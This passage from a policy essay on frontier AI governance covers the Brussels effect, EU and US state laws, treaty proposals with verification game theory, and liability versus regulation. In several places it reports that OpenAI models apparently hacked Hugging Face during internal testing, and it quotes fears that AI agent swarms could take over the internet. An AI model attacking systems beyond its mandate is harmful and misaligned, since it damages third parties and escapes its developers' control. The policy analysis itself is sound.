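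Security rules don't stop a rival from catching up in other ways. It can train a model on the answers that a better model gives to customers, a technique known as distillation. It can also hire engineers who know how the developer built the model, or reach the same result by itself. If a company publishes its weights, a rival can download them without stealing anything.

### The Brussels effect

A domestic rule can also reach foreign developers who want to sell in the country that adopts it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012. Companies will follow a strict European rule if the European market is too large to give up. If it is also cheaper to make one product than two, they will follow the rule even without a treaty in the rest of the world.

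According to Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU*, the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, which has about 450 million people. It also covers some systems that run abroad if people use their output in the EU. Without that rule, a European firm could avoid the Act by running the same system through a foreign subsidiary, as Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains.

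The second half is less certain for AI. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so tests a developer runs on the model itself benefit users everywhere. But developers can easily switch on filters and labels for Europeans alone. They can also release a model late in Europe or not at all, as McBride and Thierer complain some have done.

Chinese developers have more to gain from European customers than they used to. Zhang (2026), in an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, describes European firms moving to Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and no foreign government can switch them off. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into some of its industrial software. Yet by early August no major Chinese model developer had signed the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had. Signing the code is voluntary,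 so the Chinese companies may still comply with the binding labelling duties behind it, even though they were in no hurry to promise that they would.

The Brussels effect can make foreign commercial products safer, but it cannot stop an arms race because it depends on companies wanting to sell in the EU. If a Chinese laboratory builds a system for the army, or keeps its best model for its own research, the EU has no market access to withhold. The EU also has little influence over open weights once they are released.

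Europe also builds few of the systems it regulates, a difficulty Risse calls the "Brussels paradox" in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*. A regulator whose jurisdiction does not develop frontier systems is always reacting to systems it does not fully control. The United States has weak rules but most of the leading laboratories, so an American statute would reach OpenAI or Anthropic directly, without relying on the Brussels effect.

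### Acting first and the ozone treaty

Sunstein's other reason for acting alone is that domestic regulation may spur other countries to act. He thinks this is probably true but admits that it would take a lot to justify. In arms control, President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the 1972 convention banning them. The best environmental example is the protection of the ozone layer.

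In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all aerosol cans, although most other producing countries had made no such commitment. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community did less, capping its production capacity and cutting aerosol use of CFCs by about 30%.

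For several years this did little to help diplomacy. When treaty talks began in the 1980s, each side wanted the other to adopt the rule it already had at home. The United States and its allies proposed a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, and the Europeans proposed a worldwide cap on production capacity. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs, while their use in refrigeration, foams and solvents was growing.

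The talks on limiting CFCs changed after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 and an alliance of American CFC producers and users publicly backed international limits in September 1986. The companies expected more rules at home because an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency to force it to regulate CFCs further, and international limits would bind their foreign competitors too. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to set up a fund to help poorer countries. China and India joined soon afterwards.

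The 1978 ban helped mainly by making the threat of further American rules credible, which gave American companies a reason to want a treaty. Something similar may be starting in AI. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen its AI safety law and suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a "national standard". But OpenAI was asking for rules that would bind its American competitors, which is much less than lobbying for a treaty with China.

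The likeness fails in more important ways:

- Spray cans had cheap substitutes for CFCs, such as other gases and simple pumps, and DuPont expected to sell replacements for many other uses. A company that may not train a more capable model has no substitute to sell.
- No country could use extra CFCs against another. If Europe kept its hairspray, the United States lost some ozone but no military advantage.
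- Acting alone was clearly worthwhile. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. Sunstein used these figures in a 2007 article on climate treaties. No comparable estimate exists for a limit on AI training.
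- Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they reported a rise in emissions that they later traced largely to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere.

The EU's experience is also discouraging. It adopted the AI Act in 2024, before any comparable American law, and Washington has since moved further from international rules. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the European Commission had not decided by late September whether to tighten its own rules, partly because of the costs if other countries did not follow. Barrett's objection now affects EU decisions too, and for the EU the rivals who may not comply include the United States.

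### The EU's binding rules

The China objection hardly applies to the binding rules that governments have adopted so far. These rules require reporting, security, testing or the publication of safety plans, and none of them caps training.

The AI Act requires every developer of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers whose models pose a systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The risks they must address include loss of control and chemical or biological attacks (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt these developers, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026).

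These duties began in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand information, then evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

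The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that roughly ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and roughly twenty received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to her interview with the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). These requests do not establish that any company broke the law, and the Commission appears not to have fined any model developer under these powers yet.

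The Act has a serious gap because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. It was therefore unclear whether it covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to Uuk. Enforcement also draws political backlash. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

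### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out its duties. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

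California's law failed its first big test when state officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is partly because the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI has since proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for break-ins of this kind. Neither California nor EU law yet clearly covers attacks by one American company's models on another American company, which is the kind of harm that Sunstein's argument fits best.

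New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. New York borrowed California's thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register with the state. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has similar requirements and adds independent audits, so it comes closest to making part of the White House accord compulsory. The federal government may try to overturn these laws in court under Trump's order of December 2025.

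| Law | In force | Does it reach Chinese developers? | Penalties on frontier developers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Yes, if they offer a model in the EU; several have received requests for information | None announced |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Possibly; its definition of a developer does not turn on nationality | None announced |
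| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes, if a large enough model operates in New York | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Probably on similar terms, but no case has tested it | Not yet in force |

New York's law has the clearest wording of the three states'. It covers models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, and the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the law applies, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

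The compute thresholds may matter more than geography. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American states'. Newer Chinese models may exceed one or both thresholds. The Commission can also classify a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk if it judges the model capable enough. This gives it an advantage over the states when a developer gets strong results from little compute.

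Even a Chinese developer that clearly fell under the New York law might have no office, staff or bank account in the United States. New York could fine such a developer but would have trouble collecting the money.

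## The case for limits under a verified international agreement

A country that bans the most dangerous training runs gains little if a rival carries them out instead. Some people conclude from this that the United States should seek an agreement with its rivals rather than give up on limits. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania who sits on the House Intelligence Committee, took this view on television in late November 2026, a few weeks after losing re-election. He said that if American companies put guardrails on and China does not, "the outcome there is obvious", so it has "got to be a global solution". According to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, he wanted Washington to bring its allies together and put pressure on its adversaries.

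Fitzpatrick compared AI to the climate, which no country can fix alone. Sunstein used the same comparison to argue for acting alone, because each tonne of carbon avoided does some good. Their positions overlap, since Fitzpatrick also wants Congress to legislate and thinks the United States can stay competitive with guardrails in place. He added that China "should want to come to the table" because the threat is global. The case for an agreement depends heavily on that claim and on whether China's leaders believe it.

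### Khanna's treaty

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, is the senior member of his party on the House committee that deals with competition with China. Khanna (2026), in *US and China can't afford an AI arms race*, proposed a treaty with five pillars. In early December he listed them again at an unofficial hearing that the committee's Democrats held, according to IANS, an Indian news agency:

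- a global pause on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself
- a global pause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as "AI that exceeds human capabilities"
- mandatory kill switches
- mandatory audits
- verification strong enough to ensure that Beijing complies

Khanna wants data centre checks that would show whether a model is being trained or only used, he said in CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China*. In September he also wrote to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, asking about their kill switches and whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental body under a treaty. He admitted that they were unlikely to answer in full. VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the committee,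 doubts that Beijing would honour such a deal.

At the December hearing, Khanna conceded that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in the White House, but he named three areas where the United States and China could act sooner. Beijing would stop its AI companies from automating cyberattacks, and both governments would restrict access to advanced biology models and stop AGI "while we can".

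The steps on cyberattacks and biology look feasible because they amount to domestic rules that two countries adopt in parallel, and neither country would fall far behind if it kept its word and the other didn't. American researchers can also download a Chinese open-weight model and test whether it will help with an attack. Stopping AGI is much harder, and it is the core of the treaty that Khanna had just said would have to wait. He also wants the United States to stay ahead, and calls defeat in the AI race "an economic and national security nightmare". Beijing might reasonably suspect that he wants a pause to preserve an American lead.

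### Pacing the frontier

Some of the pressure for international limits comes from the people who build the models. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research. They wanted the option of slowing down later, because no company or country will readily slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

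Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. So the letter is better evidence of the views of senior researchers, many of whom signed, than of AI workers in general. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, thought the signatories had played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of disaster was small or 90%, officials would close it immediately.

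Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for companies to slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would still train new models, but more slowly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research on keeping AI under control would greatly reduce the risk.

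He also says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. That is plausible if China slows down at the same rate. But limits that apply only to companies in democracies would reduce that lead, unless something else, such as a chip shortage, held China back.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI wants much more than pacing. Its researchers expect that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe, so they want governments to halt its development, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty for the purpose, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates its fifteen articles. The idea of a treaty to limit training is a little older and appeared in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).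 Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join, with these limits on training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the spot |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
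| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are very low. The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and DeepSeek's training of V3 would have violated it. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling partly because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers could match a 10^25 FLOP model with about 10^24 FLOP in roughly two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, a restriction much more intrusive than counting chips.

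Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. The rule would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the 10^24 ceiling. If a country suspected a hidden site elsewhere, it could request a *challenge inspection*, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 of these inspections a year.

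A serious weakness of the procedure is that either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are those two countries. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. A Chinese veto would look suspicious, and American intelligence agencies would keep watching the site, but the United States might never find out what was inside.

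The penalties would range from extra monitoring to force. If the council confirmed a violation, it could call for sanctions or require the offender to give up hardware. Member states could also act against anyone if they had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. They could restrict trade, freeze assets or ban visas. In an emergency, or after exhausting the alternatives, they could launch targeted cyber or military attacks. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, twice what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required. During that year, the others could take steps to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

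### The assurance game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that races alone gets 4 points instead of the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. Suppose that a race also creates a danger that costs both countries 2 points, whether one of them is racing or both. This could happen if everything depends on the first system to pass some threshold of capability. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* makes the same point as Alfour, that nobody could control such a system, so the danger counts against both sides. The lone racer's payoff then falls from 4 to 2, and the table becomes:

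| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| United States races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States now does better by restraining its own, with 3 points instead of 2. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, because holding back would lose the race without removing the danger. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and neither country can move from one to the other alone.

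If the American government thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, restraint gives it 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) points on average and racing gives it 2*q* − (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. The two governments need less trust in each other when both fear the technology more. If the danger subtracted 4 points instead of 2, restraint would be better whenever *q* was above one quarter.

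Scher and colleagues call the race "lose-lose" and the apparent advantage of cheating an illusion. That is true only if the danger is real, and governments will act on what they believe about it. If Beijing thinks that racing alone is still worth 4 points, it will race, and Washington will race too if it knows this. A president who calls the warnings a hoax still faces a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to persuade both governments that the danger is real, as well as design inspections.

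### How good detection has to be

Governments that distrust each other can still rely on an agreement if cheating doesn't pay. Call a state's gain from undetected cheating *G*, its loss if the others catch it *L*, and the probability that they catch it *p*. On average, cheating pays if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

Adding *p* × *G* to both sides gives *G* > *p* × (*G* + *L*), so cheating is worthwhile only if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

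Suppose that a state would gain 4 points from a few months' lead if it cheated undetected, and lose 6 points from lost trade and a renewed race if it were caught. On average, it would lose by cheating whenever the chance of being caught was above 4/(4+6), or 40%, so inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and cheating would still not be worthwhile.

Now suppose that the winner of the race gains a permanent advantage worth 95 points, while a state caught cheating goes back to racing and loses only 5. The threshold rises to 95/100, or 0.95. Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies numbers like these. A government that believes it will also worry about the few violations that inspectors miss, since one might be enough to lose everything. It may then violate the agreement by starting its own secret project as insurance.

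The probability of detection covers the whole secret project, and detection counts only if it comes before the cheat has won. If the project takes a year and each month brings an independent chance of discovery, a 40% chance over the year requires about 4% a month, and a 95% chance requires about 22%. But a site that fools inspectors one month will probably fool them the next, so reaching either yearly chance is harder than it would be if the months were independent.

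Heavier penalties can make up for weak detection. When the gain is 95, the loss would have to be 142.5 to bring the threshold back down to 0.4. This helps explain why MIRI's draft allows military action. But an American attack on a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, so the threat is least believable between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

Fear of the technology also lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If a state that cheats successfully has a 40% chance of losing control of its system, and would then lose 95 points instead of gaining 95, its expected gain from successful cheating falls from 95 to 19. The required chance of detection falls from 0.95 to about 0.79. Agreement is hardest between governments that believe AI could bring decisive victory but do not believe they could lose control of it.

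### Whether there is time

Treaties usually take years, but Amodei wrote of dangers only months away. The United States and the Soviet Union needed six years of interrupted talks to agree in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles. Trump would also have to negotiate any AI treaty, and two thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it.

Supporters reply that governments can move fast after a crisis. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks. But they had been discussing a ban since the 1950s, and they succeeded partly because they left out underground tests, which raised a dispute over inspectors on Soviet soil. Limits on AI training could hardly work without inspectors, so someone would need to work out the inspections before a crisis.

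The employees asked for much of that in their letter. MIRI also proposes building up to its treaty in stages, beginning with a joint promise by the two governments not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Later they would set up secure channels between senior officials, notify each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together. Even people who doubt the case for slowing down support some of this. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that pacing's benefits outweigh its downsides, but they want faster work on verification. Their employer, the Institute for Progress, also recommends in its full report that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

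Even if governments prepare for an agreement, delaying it makes it harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes far more intrusive checks. More chips will also have spread around the world by then. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* suggests that a pause, once begun, could hold for a decade or more if manufacturers stopped making chips suitable for training and made only chips that run approved models.

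### Locking in an advantage

A freeze tends to favour whoever is ahead when it starts. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep running their existing models but could not train better ones. American companies have the best models, so China would stay behind with no legal way to catch up. Americans object, and Scher and colleagues accept, that the United States would give up its technological lead because it could no longer use its chips and engineers to extend it.

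Unequal limits can weaken an arms control agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

MIRI's draft avoids that kind of formal inequality. The training limits are the same for everyone, the two leading countries have equal vetoes, and members would review the agreement every three years. Negotiators could go further and give the trailing country access to the other's approved models, though American companies would surely object.

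The harder problem is that many Americans who favour talks with China also want to stay ahead of it. Anthropic, whose chief executive wants global coordination, argues that democracies must lead in AI. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A bigger lead might persuade China to negotiate, but it also gives China a stronger reason to refuse a freeze until it has caught up.

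### Who would hold the power

An agreement strict enough to stop superintelligence would give governments a lot of power over computing. Officials would register chips, approve training runs and monitor researchers who work near forbidden subjects. The United States and China would control the Executive Council, at least at first, so countries such as India and Brazil would have to obey limits they had no vote on. The largest AI companies might benefit, because they could keep selling models that newcomers would not be allowed to match. Fist and colleagues warn against creating any regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies.

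Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence it can control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. This argument applies if their main fear, that nobody could control such a system, turns out to be wrong. It is weaker for anyone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, because the monitoring would start within months to prevent a tyranny that might never come.

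In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of the laboratories and of national governments, decide how fast AI should advance. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and give people outside Washington and Beijing a say. However, it would have no inspectors or sanctions of its own, so it would still need the US and Chinese governments to enforce its decisions, including against themselves.

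## Whether it is safe to wait for harm

Even if China and Russia had no AI industry, Congress would have to choose between setting rules for developers now and letting courts deal with the damage afterward. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compared these two approaches for dangerous activities in general. He found that the choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

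### Shavell's four factors

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Suppose a developer spends *x* on safety, and an accident costing *h* has probability *p*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. Society does best when the total *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h* is lowest. A developer that always had to pay for the harm in full would face the same total, so it would choose the right amount of safety without any official needing to understand its models. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out this result for *strict liability*, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless. Courts more often apply a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took too little care. A judge must then decide how much care was enough, which is nearly as hard as writing a safety rule.

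Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, and this favours liability, because a poorly informed regulator will demand the wrong precautions. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that even sophisticated rules cannot anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. But developers can be ignorant too. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its own models had attacked Hugging Face until it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that AI's possible harms are so unpredictable that liability is unlikely to make companies take full account of them.

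**Ability to pay.** A developer with $200 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion of harm can lose only the $200 billion, so liability encourages it to treat the accident as a fifth as bad as it is. Shavell calls this the *judgment-proof problem*. One remedy is to make companies buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums spread the expected losses over time, so a company pays for its risk every year instead of only after a disaster. This works best when insurers can see how careful each company is; otherwise, insurance may make companies less careful. Frontier AI has not yet produced frequent disasters, so insurers have few claims from which to calculate a premium.

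*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, but the Act caps what they owe. Operators also need a licence, so Congress did not rely on insurance alone.

Victims may not know who harmed them, or may prefer not to sue. After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A public-interest law group sued OpenAI instead on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked a court to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

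California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves. If a court found one violation for each of 80 incidents and held both named OpenAI entities responsible, the penalty would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Even so, the fixed penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

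The plaintiffs in both suits also ask the court to order OpenAI to change its future conduct. Shavell treats such an injunction as a form of regulation that a private party starts, so the plaintiffs are partly seeking a rule before the next harm occurs.

Courts can raise damages to make up for the cases in which a company escapes liability. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) would have a company that is held liable for only one in four of its accidents pay four times the harm in that one case. For a catastrophe, this makes the judgment-proof problem worse, because the company could not pay for the harm even once. The developer may also be only indirectly connected to the harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds liability reasonably well suited to many harms from AI, but weakest for governing the development of frontier models.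 Proposals such as SB 1047 would have used it to make developers liable for what their customers did to other people.

**Administrative cost** mostly favours waiting. A liability system costs little until something goes wrong, while a regulator needs staff every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Supervision is also cheaper when there are few companies to supervise, as there are at the AI frontier.

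Another weakness of the negligence rule is that it may not discourage a company from doing too much of a risky activity. A developer that takes reasonable care in each experiment may escape liability for all of them, so it has no reason to run fewer. Shavell gives research and development as an example of an activity for which courts find it hard to judge how much is too much.

Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for and a court can trace, such as a few hacked accounts, but badly for a disaster whose damages exceed what the company can pay. Liability and regulation also make up for each other's failures, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both is generally best.

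### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a legislator who wants rules may not know what to put in them. In *The social control of technology*, a book about earlier technologies, Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

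Leaded petrol fits the second half of the dilemma. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and engines and refineries depended on it by the time governments acted against it half a century later. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Leaded petrol fits the first half less well, because some doctors had warned of lead poisoning from the start, so uncertainty about harm, though sometimes real, can also be an excuse.

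*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become known late because young technologies keep changing and show their effects only as people use them widely. Shen (2026) thinks AI makes the problem worse, because it develops quickly, its workings are opaque, and failures can spread from one system to another. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Adam Thierer connects the Collingridge dilemma with how quickly people get used to new tools and expect better ones, while governments become less able to adapt.

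Chesterman (2023) concludes that the question for emerging technologies is when to regulate, not whether. A sceptic could draw the stronger conclusion that early rules are guesswork and late ones are futile.

The dilemma fits AI imperfectly, because some of the harm comes early. An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the problem came to light without millions of people using the model first. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, quoted in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), points out that the difficulty of controlling a finished AI system does not make its development harder to regulate. The second half of the dilemma fits open-weight models very well, since nobody can recall them even a day after release.

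Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He wanted people to choose technologies that would be easy to correct after a mistake. For AI, that would favour releasing a model to a few users first and keeping its weights on the developer's servers. It would also favour laws that are easy to amend, since a fixed compute threshold may stay in force long after better algorithms have made it pointless.

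### Option value

Keeping a choice open can be worth money. Suppose a company could publish a model's weights today for a benefit of $10 billion, but there is a 10% chance that the model would enable $60 billion of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $10 billion − $6 billion = $4 billion. If the company instead waits a year for tests that settle whether the model is safe, it loses $2 billion of the benefit through delay, but it publishes only if the model is safe. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × $8 billion = $7.2 billion. The extra $3.2 billion is the *option value* of waiting.

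Now suppose the company offers the model only through its own servers and can withdraw it before any harm occurs. If it starts now, it gets $10 billion if the model is safe and keeps the first year's $2 billion if it is not, an average of $9.2 billion. Starting now is better than waiting because the company can still withdraw the model if it turns out to be unsafe.

The same reasoning can count against regulation. A rule may force companies to spend money they can't recover, or close a laboratory whose researchers then scatter. If waiting a year would show that the rule was unnecessary, the option to wait is also valuable. Whether to wait depends on which mistake would be harder to reverse. An audit requirement is easy to repeal, but a long pause is harder to undo if the lost time could permanently decide a race.

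*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes the loss of something unique from other kinds of irreversible loss. Every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only forwards. A company can replace a ruined server, so that loss is mostly financial, but a patient who dies can't be replaced, even if a court can put a price on the death.

### Sunstein on precaution

Cass Sunstein, who later defended domestic AI rules against the China objection, was a well-known critic of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that governments should act against a danger before they have proof. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejected the strong version, which makes those who create a potential risk prove that their activity is safe. He objected that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. For example, banning AI that finds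 software flaws would stop some attacks but also leave flaws unrepaired.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts as sensible the weaker versions of the precautionary principle, which hold that a lack of decisive evidence should not by itself rule out regulation. He quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration to that effect. The declaration refers to "cost-effective measures", so a government that relies on it still has to consider costs.

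In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. For AI, a government might pay inspectors to learn how training runs work, or require companies to build a means of shutting down their models, without yet restricting what anyone trains. Like insurance, these measures cost money even if the danger never comes.

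In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives three reasons for extra care with catastrophic risks. People fail to grasp how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Politicians delay when the costs of acting are immediate and the benefits are distant. And regulators often face uncertainty, meaning that they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. All three reasons apply to AI, although the second depends on how soon the danger arrives. Sunstein's own objection to precautionary principles still partly applies to this one, because an opponent of limits on AI can also appeal to it if they think that China winning the AI race would be catastrophic and permanent.

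### The cost-benefit test

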